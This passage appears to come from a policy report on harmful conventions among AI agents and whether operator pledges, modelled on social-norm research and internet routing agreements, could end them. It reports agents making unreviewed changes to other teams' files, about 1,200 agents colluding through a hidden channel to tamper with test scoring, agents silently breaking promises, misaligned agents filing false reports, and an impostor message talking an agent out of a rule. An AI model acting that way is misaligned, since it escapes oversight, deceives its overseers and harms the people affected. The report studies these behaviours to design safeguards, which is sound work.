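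A group's position matters as well as its size. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents, most of which had only a few partners while some had dozens. At this scale, they used recorded probabilities of how four models respond to a given history instead of running the models live. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when those agents had the most partners, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. If this holds outside the simulation, one agent that deals with thousands of others could matter more to a pledge than hundreds that deal with only a few.

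Each of these experiments used copies of a single model, and most of the models were small or old by 2026. The agents were also choosing between words of equal value. The experiments therefore show that agents can become locked into a convention and that a minority can sometimes move them, but not that agents would keep a convention when a better one was available.

### Harmful habits in more realistic work

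In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave pairs of agents separate programming tasks in a shared workspace. Each agent could change its own files but had to ask a reviewer for any change to files it did not own. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents began making these changes for each other without review, although nobody had told them to and the helpers gained nothing by it.

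The researchers tested four models from 2026. Agents did at least one such favour in 59% of runs in an artificial setting and in 95% of runs based on real software projects. In tasks where the obvious change would break an absent team's work, 44% of the favours broke it, although a safe alternative was always available. The rate ranged from almost zero with Claude Sonnet 5.5 to as much as 75% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

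These favours are closer to real deployment than a game of letters, but they are not a convention in this report's sense. In each run, one agent always needed help and the other never did, so the helper could have stopped at any time without losing anything, whatever other agents did.

Agents have also organised themselves on a much larger scale. Passaro and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and together tampered with the scoring of a test, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Flint and colleagues, apparently describing the same incident, write that the agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a shared channel and developed conventions for using it within hours. The incident is good evidence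 that agents can form harmful conventions without anyone planning them. However, one company ran all the agents, so it did not need a pledge to stop them.

So far, there is less evidence from places where agents of many operators meet. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents there and found many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined how agents share risky instructions and reports that they regulate one another selectively. But it is unclear how much of the activity comes from people, and neither study measured any harm to operators from their agents' habits.

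### Who gains from the habit?

Whether a pledge could help depends on who gains from the habit. Nobody appears to have documented a real case, but suppose agents from many firms have come to expect a password in every message and don't reply to an agent that leaves its password out. Every operator risks a leak, and none benefits from seeing the others' passwords. If a deal is worth 10 and the risk of a leak reduces that by 4, the operators face the same payoffs as the families in the marriage model, and each would gladly stop if enough others did.

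Even in this case, agents have an option that families lack. A girl is either cut or not, whoever her suitors turn out to be, but an agent can send a password only to partners who require it. It can also accept messages with or without one. An operator could therefore stop requiring passwords immediately without losing a deal, and if all operators did this, nobody would need to send one. Agents are stuck with the convention only if they have to treat all partners alike or cannot tell what a partner expects.

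Prices are different because operators may profit from the convention. Flint and colleagues note that pricing agents can settle on any of many price levels, including some above the competitive level, without explicit communication. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a hypothetical example in an energy market. Suppose two sellers each earn 6 a day at the high price and 3 at the competitive price. A pledge to charge the competitive price might well hold, because a seller who raised its price alone would lose customers. But neither seller has any reason to sign it. Customers or a regulator would have to apply pressure, as voters could against duellists.

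In other cases each operator gains from a harmful habit whatever the others do. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that post misleading content to compete for attention. Even if all the operators would prefer that everyone market honestly, any one of them could win attention by breaking a promise to do so. This is the same problem as the two factories on the lake, so someone has to check that operators keep the promise and penalise those who don't.

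The harm may also fall entirely on outsiders, such as the absent team in the experiment on favours. Darius and colleagues describe another possibility, in which agents that handle welfare cases end up scoring citizens although nobody decided they should. The operators might never notice such a habit, let alone want to pledge against it.

| Habit | Who bears the harm | What happens to an operator that stops alone? | What does an operator gain by resuming after all have stopped? |
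|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords in messages | The operators | It loses deals, unless its agent can adapt to each partner | Nothing |
| Prices above the competitive level | Customers | It may win customers until its rivals cut prices too | Nothing, unless its rivals follow |
| Misleading marketing | The audience, and perhaps other operators | It loses attention | Attention |
| Favours that bypass review | The absent team | The helper's operator loses nothing, but the other operator's task may fail | Finished tasks, for the operator whose agent needs help |

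Only the password habit matches the marriage model. A real habit may be harder to classify than these examples, because some operators may profit from it while others only tolerate it.

### Who does the choosing?

A family decides whether to join a pledge and then acts on its decision. With AI agents, someone other than the agent bears the consequences of what it does. The agent chooses what to write, its operator sets its instructions, a developer trained the model it runs on, and a platform may control which other agents it meets. Each of them could change a convention in a different way.

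Agents respond to one another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority's pull on an agent's opinion was about as strong in groups of 500 as in groups of 20, or stronger. This doesn't mean that agents would respond sensibly to a pledge to abandon a convention. According to *NormGym* (2026), agents that join an unfamiliar community learn its rules only from their own violations, not from watching others follow or break them. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents trying to gain entry to a group copied unnecessary behaviour, even under explicit penalties. Such an agent could pick up a harmful habit from its partners and miss the signs that they had dropped it.

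Agents' expectations of one another may still offer a way to influence their behaviour. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had groups of four agents decide how much of a 10-point allowance to put into a shared pot. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what members typically contributed and what they ought to contribute, and later reminded it of its answers. This alone raised average contributions by about 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the model. In three of the four models, agents also moved their next contribution towards the amount they had said was right. The researchers don't treat these answers as human-like beliefs, but the result suggests that what agents expect of one another can affect their behaviour, as Bicchieri argues for people, and that asking about those expectations can change how they act.

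An operator's instructions can change the convention more directly, if they address the right behaviour. In further tests with one model, GPT-6-Luna, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send their requests only to the reviewer. Favours fell only from 86% of tasks to 61%, because helpers saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. When the researchers instead told agents to change only what their own task required, the favours stopped. This protected the absent team, but the tasks of the agents that needed help then failed.

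An operator can end this habit in its own agents without waiting for anyone. If it ended the password habit alone, its agents would lose deals with agents that still expected passwords, which is the argument for a joint commitment among operators.

A platform can change what agents see and whom they deal with. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the shared channel, the share of tasks with favours fell from 86% to 20%. A platform can also impose penalties. Ye and Steinhardt found in three simulated environments that enforcement resisted manipulation better when it tracked each agent's reliability over time and raised the penalty for repeated violations. Penalties suit habits like misleading marketing, where operators would otherwise be tempted to break their promises. For the password habit, a platform could refuse to deliver any message that contained a password. Operators would then have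 no reason to demand one, although the habit could survive wherever agents met outside the platform.

A developer that changes its model can alter the behaviour of many operators' agents at once. In the naming games, agents on different models favoured different names, and the number of agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely between models. Developers may therefore already be influencing which conventions agents settle on, without intending to.

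### When could one developer replace a pledge by thousands?

Sweden's switch to driving on the right did not need a pledge, because one authority could move everyone at the same hour. A developer might be able to do nearly the same if its model ran enough of the agents. The marriage model gives a rough estimate of how many it would need. Suppose an update makes a developer's agents stop sending passwords and refuse messages that contain them, and that agents meet at random. If a deal is worth 10 and the password risk is a loss of 4, the tipping point is 30% and the self-sustaining group is 60%, the same as for the families.

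If the update reached fewer than 30% of agents, the developer's own customers would have a reason to reverse it. Above 30%, every other operator would gain by following, but the developer's customers would be worse off than before the update until the share reached 60%. A developer could avoid this loss by having its agents leave out passwords unless a partner insisted on one. The change would then be less abrupt, but it would put less pressure on the other operators.

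No one has tested these figures with agents. Ashery and colleagues list groups that mix different models for future work, so there is little evidence on whether a change in one model would spread to agents running on another.

The update would also have to determine what the agents do. If the habit comes from operators' instructions, a new model may follow the same instructions. Operators could also use instructions to restore the old behaviour, or keep using the earlier version of the model. They would have little reason to resist changing the password habit if enough others were changing too. But sellers that profited from high prices could tell their agents to keep prices high, or switch to another developer. The developer could then do little alone, and a pledge among the few developers with widely used models might matter more than one among thousands of operators.

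A developer could also spread a bad convention as quickly as a good one. Flint and colleagues point out that adding a new model to a population of agents can change how many agents it takes to overturn a convention, so a group that was hard to tip may become easy to tip. One developer's release of a new version could therefore make a safer convention unstable, even if every operator had kept the pledge.

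## Which parts of the pledge could operators of AI agents use?

Nobody appears to have organised a pledge among operators, so an invented case is the best way to see what might carry over. Suppose that agents at thousands of firms place orders, change delivery addresses and approve refunds by sending one another messages. An agent acts on any request that names a firm it knows, without asking for proof that the firm authorised it, and impostors exploit this. A firm could stop its own losses by having its agent demand proof, but its customers' agents do not supply any, so the customers would take their orders elsewhere.

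The case fits the marriage model if *b* is the value of a completed deal and *c* is a firm's expected loss per deal from false requests. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4 as before, each firm earns 6 per deal when every firm accepts requests without proof, and would earn 10 if every firm gave and demanded proof. If a deal fails whenever the two firms' practices differ, a firm that changes alone earns nothing.

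### A promise with two halves

The operators' equivalent of the Chinese families' promise about daughters and sons is a promise that their agents will give proof with every request and refuse requests without it. If firms meet at random, the tipping point is 30% and the self-sustaining group is 60%, as for the families. If members do half of their business with one another, the figures fall to 10% and 20%.

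Some mixed deals would probably succeed, because an agent that does not demand proof can usually ignore any proof it receives and process the request anyway. A firm that joins the pledge therefore keeps the deals in which its own agent makes the request. Suppose each firm makes the request in half of its deals and receives it in the other half. A lone firm that demands proof then earns 5, only 1 less than before. The tipping point is again 10% and the self-sustaining group 20%, because half of the deals go through regardless of the other firm's practice. If members also did half their business with one another, each would earn at least 7.5, so a group of any size would do better than under the old habit.

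The part of the promise about giving proof makes it easier for other firms to insist on proof, and the part about refusing requests without proof gives other firms a reason to supply it. The table compares two markets in which 30% of firms give proof. In the first, all of those firms also refuse requests without it. In the second, most of them accept requests with or without proof, and only 5% of all firms refuse those without it.

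| What the firm does | Payoff if 30% refuse | Payoff if 5% refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no proof and accepts everything | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| Gives proof and accepts everything | 6 | 6 |
| Gives proof and refuses requests without it | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A firm that does neither gains 2 by making the full promise in the first market but only 0.75 in the second, so if giving proof costs 1 per deal, the promise is worth making only in the first. Operators whose agents accept both kinds of request therefore weaken the pressure on everyone else, and they keep losing money to impostors.

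Members will be tempted early on to give proof but still accept requests without it. A firm that does this earns 6 whatever the others do, while a firm that refuses such requests earns less than 6 until 20% of firms give proof. The association could therefore have members first attach proof to all their requests, which loses them no deals, and agree on a later date from which all of them refuse requests without it.

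Operators of AI agents can easily keep such a date. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that AI systems can make changes in days that might take an organisation months. But an operator can also change its agent's instructions back in days.

### What would count as proof?

Several ways to prove an agent's identity or authority already exist or have been proposed. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user signs a mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a credential that names the agent, its user, the task and an expiry date. The owner signs it after a biometric check. Under *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension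 to a common login standard, a service could refuse an agent whose credentials it cannot verify.

Members would have to agree on which forms to accept, and that is itself a small coordination game. A list of acceptable forms would be easier to join than a single standard, because firms that already use one of them would have nothing to change.

None of these forms is likely to stop every false request. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a mock system in which four parties handle healthcare reimbursements and agents pass authority to one another. The system rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. Its remaining weakness was not checking whether the authority an agent passed on was narrower than its own. In a separate experiment, a go-between holding the parties' shared key could alter the stated authority and still produce valid evidence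 for it.

Weak proof makes the pledge harder to start. Suppose proof prevents only three quarters of the losses, so a firm that demands it still loses 1 per deal. In the version of the model where half of mixed deals succeed, the tipping point rises from 10% to 20%, and the self-sustaining group from 20% to 40%.

### Which firms have to join?

An agent's reference group is the set of firms it deals with, which may not include its owner's competitors. A distributor of car parts, for example, competes with other distributors, but its agent deals with garages and manufacturers. A pledge among distributors alone would be like a pledge among families that have daughters but no sons, because members would rarely deal with one another. The pledge could still work if every distributor joined, since garages would then have nowhere else to buy. But the distributors would then be competitors acting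 together to put pressure on their customers, which is the sort of conduct competition law is meant to prevent.

It would be better to recruit along the supply chain. A distributor can see from its records which partners it deals with most, while families in a marriage market could only estimate this. If 12 garages account for half of its deals and they all join, half of its deals will be with other members. But each garage may buy only a twentieth of its parts from this distributor, so the garages' other suppliers have to join too, and then some of those suppliers' other customers. The people of Keur Simbara faced a similar problem when they consulted their relatives in ten villages before declaring.

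Garages may see little reason to join, because they mostly send requests and impostors mostly cheat the firms that receive them. The model doesn't reflect this difference, since it assumes that every firm sends and receives requests equally often. A garage benefits if impostors have been placing orders in its name, or if its suppliers are about to demand proof anyway. Otherwise the distributor may have to pay for the change, perhaps by offering a discount on orders that include proof.

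Online marketplaces offer a quicker route, because many firms that trade with one another already use the same marketplace. The marketplace could publish a register of the pledge's members, much as the Chinese campaigners recorded names at public meetings. An agent choosing between two equally good suppliers could then pick the one on the register. This would increase the share of deals between members without requiring them to refuse deals with anyone else. Recruiting firms with many trading partners first also makes sense, since the simulated conventions of Passaro and colleagues were much easier to overturn from well-connected positions.

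A firm with only a few regular partners may not need a pledge at all. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that no individual acting alone can change what counts as appropriate among strangers, though deliberate collective action can. Among family and friends, however, one person's conduct can make a large difference. Similarly, a firm can settle the question of proof with each regular partner in a phone call. The case for a pledge is strongest where agents keep meeting agents they have never dealt with.

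### Could a joint refusal break competition law?

The pledge gets its force from refusing requests, but this also creates the main legal risk. In the United States, competitors who agree not to deal with someone may be taking part in a group boycott, which can violate the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels. It is unclear how courts would treat a joint demand for proof.

The closest current dispute concerns AI developers that want to slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and a narrow antitrust waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that authorities could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology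 Q3 2026 Update* reports a lawsuit over alleged coordination of this kind.

US officials have not welcomed the idea of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). But other current and former officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* think the law already leaves room for genuine cooperation on safety. OpenAI also sees no need for a waiver (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). The debate continued in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

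A demand for proof should be easier to defend than a slowdown, because every firm can still sell as much as it likes and any firm can meet the condition. However, the antitrust reassurances available so far mostly concern sharing information. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Operators could therefore probably warn one another about impostors' methods, but the statement does not cover joint refusals. Neither does a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and biological threats.

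New US guidance may eventually address the gap. The FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026). The topics they listed include "agreements that adopt conditions for dealing with competitors", according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. A pledge to demand proof would be such an agreement if any of its members compete.

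Operators in the European Union could not avoid the problem by leaving their pledge unwritten. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) cites a senior European Commission official, who said of pricing algorithms that the Commission can act without showing a formal agreement if it can show concerted practices or an exchange of information. A marketplace or developer that imposed the rule by itself would not need an agreement, but a dominant one would have to consider the Commission's new guidance on how dominant companies exclude others, which the Legal 500 update also covers.

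Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit what they tell one another, keep making their own decisions and check whether they are shutting anyone out. The advice to decide independently is hard to reconcile with a promise that takes effect only if enough others sign. Operators could instead publish the result of a poll and let each firm decide for itself whether to demand proof. This would give them less assurance than a promise, though a poll alone made change more likely in Andreoni and colleagues' colour experiment.

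Operators could also refuse some of a firm's requests without refusing all contact with it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called SAGA that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. With this separation, anyone could still ask a member's agent about prices or stock, and would need proof only to place an order.

The cost of proof can also shut out small firms in practice. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, criticised Amodei's proposal, arguing that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules. Members could partly answer such an objection by accepting free forms of proof and letting outsiders help draw up the list. US firms could also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan before they act on it.

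### Why should operators vote before they declare?

In the Somali trial, announcing a secret vote worked better than the public circle, which seemed to help only where people already expected support. If operators held a public declaration and few took part, they might likewise convince everyone that the habit would continue. A neutral body could reduce this risk by asking each firm privately whether it would demand proof, and what share of its partners would have to do so first.

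The second question matters because firms' thresholds probably differ. With both answers, the pollster could work out whether other firms would follow a first group, and which firms would have the most influence on the rest. It could also ask firms to guess one another's answers, as the researchers did in Somalia. The case for publishing the results is strongest if support is higher than firms had guessed.

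If the pollster promises to publish only good results, firms will take a missing announcement as a sign of a bad one. It would be safer for the pollster not to say in advance when the poll will close or whether it will publish a result. The pollster should also publish only totals and ask nothing about prices, customers or output, since the firms answering would be competitors.

The pollster should question operators, not their agents. Muralidharan and colleagues found that asking agents about their expectations can change how they act, and so change what the poll is measuring. When asked what members ought to contribute to the shared pot, one of their four models gave no answer about a quarter of the time. After the researchers disrupted the groups, the agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their behaviour. A poll of agents could therefore suggest that a market had abandoned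 a habit while its agents were still following it.

### Who would notice a broken promise?

Mackie thinks Chinese families kept their pledges for fear of losing face. That fear will keep a firm to its promise only if someone can find out what its agents do, and outsiders cannot easily see whether an agent accepts requests without proof.

Operators could test agents by sending them false requests, as shops use mystery customers. If an agent wrongly accepts 5% of requests without proof, 60 tests have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At 1%, the same chance requires about 300 tests. The tests have to look like ordinary business, because an agent that recognises a test could refuse it and still accept other requests without proof.

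Logs can supplement the tests. Google's payment protocol already returns receipts, so a member could show an auditor which proof it received for each order. Logs are less useful for detecting deals with impostors, which matter most, because a careless firm can leave out a request it should have refused, and the impostor will not report it.

Members could also report one another, but some may file false reports. Ye and Steinhardt simulated agents that competed for customers on social media, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. Half of the agents were badly behaved, in some runs because the researchers had trained them on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. These agents filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had taught them to. When a single report could remove an agent, well-behaved agents disappeared almost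 as fast as bad ones in two of the three settings.

The researchers tried having a small model check each report and removing any agent whose report failed. This worked very well in some settings, but it punished honest mistakes and in one case did worse than chance. The most reliable method gave each agent a reputation score and weighted its reports accordingly. Agents began at 2/3. If the first false report affects the score three times as much as a true one, and each later false report affects it more, the score falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. An agent that files five true and five false reports ends up at about 0.13, compared with about 0.54 if true and false reports had equal weight.

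This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The results come from simulations in which a more capable model decided who had broken the rules, whereas a pledge association would have no such judge. Still, the study is a good reason not to expel a member solely because a rival accuses it. Expelling a firm over a false report could also cause legal trouble, because the firm would lose business through its competitors' joint action.

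### Will the agents do what their operators promised?

An operator that signs the pledge makes a promise for a program that may not comply. Choudhury and colleagues stopped the unreviewed favours by restricting the agents that did them, which suggests that operators should give the firmest instruction to the agent that receives requests. If operators only told requesting agents to attach proof, the receiving agent could still act without it.

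An agent might also skip the check when the service that verifies proof goes down and a customer is waiting, much as those favours began when the reviewer was unavailable. The pledge should therefore include a rule for outages, and the safest rule is that orders wait. Putting the check in ordinary software that blocks a request before the model sees it would be safer than relying on any such rule, because the outcome would not depend on how the model interprets its instructions.

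An impostor could also try to talk an agent out of the rule. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested models in a simulated workplace chat where an agent had made a promise to one colleague. Larger models and those that reason at length tended to drop the promise when anyone directly told them to, while smaller ones kept it even after the colleague had released them from it. Telling the agents who had the right to release them and keeping a written record of each promise both helped. The tests used scripted replies in English, so real conversations might go differently, but an impostor could easily send a message such as "the proof rule is suspended today."

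Agents may also make promises they cannot keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes replies in which an agent relies on an ability it lacks in its deployment. For example, an agent might tell its partners that it checks every signature when it has no tool for doing so.

### Could agents make the pledge themselves?

If agents could bind themselves, operators might not need to organise anything. An agent would announce that it demanded proof, others would follow, and the habit would change.

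In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a public promise in each of six games, then let them choose in private. The models broke the promise in about 57% of cases, and most of them usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking it. This evidence is discouraging, but it comes from a weak form of commitment, since the models didn't choose their promises and faced no penalty for breaking them.

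A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the same model could be reliable in one game and unreliable in another. The agents made their own announcements and played for ten rounds in groups of five. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split the bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive meal. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements. In Weakest Link, a coordination game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in 1,000 decisions.

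This is what we would expect if agents keep promises that benefit them. It suggests that their announcements would be more reliable for a habit like the one in the invented case, where firms gain nothing by backing out once enough others have changed, than for misleading marketing. But GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements in the first round of Weakest Link and improved only with repetition, which an agent that meets a stranger once doesn't get.

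In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. This led to differences in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If the agents in a market run on different models, an announcement by one may mean little to another. Operators would do better to make the promise themselves, enforce it in software and have their agents show partners the credential.

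In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the platform gave agents rules that they never agreed to, so the experiments do not test promises. They suggest that a platform can hold agents to a rule without their agreement, provided that someone checks the reports. A pledge by the agents would add little. An operator's pledge adds more, because the operator can change the software and can lose money or reputation if it breaks the pledge.

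### Who is missing from the agreement?

The firms in the invented case count only their own losses. Suppose customers also lose 3 on each deal because impostors use their names and addresses. The firms would ignore this loss when they answered the poll, and the pledge would not address it if it required only proof that protected the firms.

Legal liability could penalize careless firms, as Beecher wanted voters to penalize duellists. If the law made firms compensate their customers, the loss per deal would rise from 4 to 7. Where half of mixed deals succeed, the only firm demanding proof would still earn 5, while a firm that accepts everything would earn only 3. Each firm would then gain by demanding proof whatever the others did, and nobody would need a pledge.

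A pledge's survival can also depend on outsiders. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people resist or evade an arrangement when they have no real part in the decisions that affect them. If an agent refuses customers a refund because they lack the right credential, they may blame the pledge, even if the pledge was meant to protect them. Operators could reduce that risk by giving customers' groups and small suppliers a say in which forms of proof members accept, and by making sure that people without any credential can still reach a human.

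## Have companies kept joint pledges?

The firms that run the internet's networks have already made a promise much like the one imagined for agents. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separate networks, and each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them, so one network can claim another's addresses and receive the traffic meant for them. Criminals have stolen cryptocurrency this way, and engineers sometimes claim other networks' addresses by mistake. *Understanding Route Origin Validation (ROV) Deployment in the Real World* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from October 2021 in which a single network announced 3,786 blocks of addresses in conflict with 972 other networks in 42 countries.

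In 2014 a group of operators responded with MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), which the non-profit Internet Society hosts. According to *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022), an internet provider that joins must record its own routes in a public database, check its customers' announcements so that it doesn't pass on false ones, and keep its contact details up to date. Most members can choose whether to block data that leaves their network with a forged sender address, which attackers use to hide their location when they flood a victim with traffic.

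Recording routes is like giving proof, and checking customers' announcements is like demanding it, but this demand is weaker than the one in the invented case. According to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, a network that checks signed records drops an announcement that contradicts a record but accepts one that has no record. An operator that records nothing therefore loses no traffic, so the checks put little pressure on outsiders to join.

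### Which promises did members keep?

A route record protects its owner on networks that check such records, so it becomes more useful as more networks check. Once most do, an operator has no reason to delete its record, so this part of the pledge is close to a coordination game. Checking customers' announcements mostly protects other networks, and it can annoy customers who pay the operator to carry their routes. Blocking forged addresses protects only other networks, because it doesn't keep forged traffic out of the operator's own. An operator can save money by leaving both jobs to others, which makes them social dilemmas.

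Members' compliance followed the same order. Du and colleagues measured compliance with the first two promises in May 2022. The figures on forged addresses come from Luckie, Beverly and colleagues' *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, for which volunteers ran a program that tried to send forged packets from whatever network they were using.

| Promise | Members that complied | Comparison with non-members |
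|---|---|---|
| Record own routes | 95% of internet providers | Small members were about 2.5 times as likely to have signed records for all their routes |
| Check customers' announcements | 83% | Among large networks, the worst member passed on under 15% faulty routes and the worst non-member 41% |
| Block forged addresses | 75% in tests that visitors probably ran | 78% of networks in general |

The 83% includes networks that carried no customers' routes and so had nothing to check. Of the 435 members that did carry them, 301 (69%) passed on no faulty ones. But the standard is strict, since a single faulty route counts as a failure. None of the 24 largest members met it, although only 2.5% of the routes the typical one passed on were faulty.

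Members' failure to block forged addresses was harder to excuse. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 member organisations had declared on the MANRS website that they blocked packets with forged addresses. MANRS asks applicants to submit a test result, and in tests that members probably ran themselves, only 11% of networks let forged packets out. The figure was 25% in tests that visitors probably ran, no better than for networks in general. *Martians Among Us (2025)* later identified 6,922 networks that had carried packets with invalid addresses in 2023. Of these, 359 were MANRS members, including 124 known not to block forged addresses.

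This order fits the theory, but the promises also differ in other ways. Anyone can look up a route record, but only a test from inside a network can show whether it blocks forged addresses. Internet providers meet the promise on route records if 90% of their routes are in order. For most members, blocking forged addresses is only a recommendation.

Members may also have been better run before they joined. MANRS audits applicants, so careless operators are less likely to get in. By May 2022 signed records covered 58% of members' addresses and 30% of everyone else's. But Du and colleagues trace much of members' recent growth to a new programme for cloud companies, which brought in Amazon and Cloudflare. The gap may therefore be due more to who joined than to the effect of joining. A firm can also choose which of its networks to enrol. In 2022, 117 member organisations announced some of their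 addresses from networks they had left out of the pledge.

### Private reminders and public lists

Conference slides from MANRS (2022) describe a nine-member committee that can recommend suspending or expelling members that fall short, but Du and colleagues found no rigorous enforcement. The Internet Society sent each member a private monthly report on its compliance and declined to name those that failed. The researchers contacted six non-compliant operators. Five replied, and two of those did not know the reports existed.

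Private messages seem to achieve little. Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to operators whose networks let forged packets out, and saw no burst of repairs after each batch. In April 2018 they began posting monthly lists of such networks to operators' public mailing lists, and repairs rose from about 11 a month to about 21. In Brazil, the share of exposed networks that made a repair rose from 21% in the year before the lists to 31% in the year after, though a national training programme may have helped. Even so, the researchers still found nearly 13 times as many unrepaired blocks of addresses as repaired ones.

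Qin and colleagues tested private emails in a randomised experiment on 962 networks that had passed on false routes. One version told operators that about 35% of networks worldwide already filtered such routes and that most MANRS participants had promised to. Within eight weeks, 5 of the 136 networks that received it began filtering, compared with 11 of the 138 that received no email. The difference could be due to chance, and none of the other versions had a clear effect either. The message may have been self-defeating, since it also showed operators that most networks don't filter.

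Operators' explanations also suggest a social dilemma. Qin and colleagues surveyed operators about filtering and received 82 replies. About 44% of respondents said they lacked the time, and 23% said some customers didn't want their announcements dropped. Only 8.5% gave the answer one would expect in a coordination game, that they were waiting because filtering works fully only when most networks do it.

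Firms sometimes avoid being checked. In 2012 a US advisory group wrote a voluntary code for internet providers on fighting networks of hijacked computers. According to Luckie and colleagues, providers refused when the regulator asked them to say publicly whether they would follow the code, so nobody could tell whether it worked. Luckie and colleagues also think that internet traffic with forged addresses will largely disappear only if equipment makers block it by default. Similarly, one AI developer could move thousands of operators at once by changing its model.

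### Did other networks follow?

Networks outside the MANRS pledge have adopted route records in large numbers. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that on 1 May 2024 signed records covered most routes for IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, for the first time. The figure for MANRS participants was 71%. Only 1.6% of networks take part in MANRS, according to *SAV Deployment Status* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, so much of the growth must have come from outside the pledge.

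It is less clear that the pledge caused this. Large carriers began dropping false routes between 2018 and 2020, which gave every network a better reason to record its own. Some of those carriers belonged to MANRS and some did not, and no one has separated the effect of the pledge from that of the carriers' decisions. Networks have no such reason to act on forged addresses, and Luckie and colleagues found no measurable improvement on that problem across the internet in a decade.

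In Qin and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents filtered or intended to filter all their customers' announcements, as MANRS asks, compared with 45% for announcements from the larger networks that connect them to the rest of the internet. Qin and colleagues suggest that MANRS may be the reason for the difference. In their simulations, however, filtering announcements from the larger networks stopped more false routes. It also does not upset paying customers. If they are right, MANRS drew operators towards the less useful kind of filtering. An association of AI operators could make the same mistake if it fixed the details of its pledge before testing them.

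### Software makers: many signatures, few measurements

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) invited software companies to promise measurable progress on security within a year. The seven goals in its *Secure by Design Pledge* include fewer default passwords and wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Others concern installing security patches and publishing a policy for people who report flaws.

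The pledge grew quickly from 68 companies to more than 250, according to CISA. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, a post by the security company Bright Defense, gives a total of 367. Like Tostan's count of declarations, these figures don't show how many signers have changed their practices.

Evidence of change comes mostly from the companies and from CISA. After six months, signatories told reporters that they had made significant improvements, according to The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*. Jack Cable, who helped lead the project at CISA, thought it had "exceeded expectations". CISA also links to progress reports written by the companies. Each signatory decides how to meet a goal and how to show that it has done so, and may start with only some of its products. Nobody appears to have compared signatories with other software makers, so we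 don't know whether the pledge improved security.

The incentives were mixed. A software maker pays for better security, but much of the benefit goes to customers, who can't easily judge security before they buy. This gives companies a reason to do no more than their rivals. But customers can check some goals themselves, such as whether a product comes with a default password, and large buyers can put the seven goals in their contracts. This suggests that companies would do better on the goals customers can check, and a study could test this.

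### AI developers and the 2023 commitments

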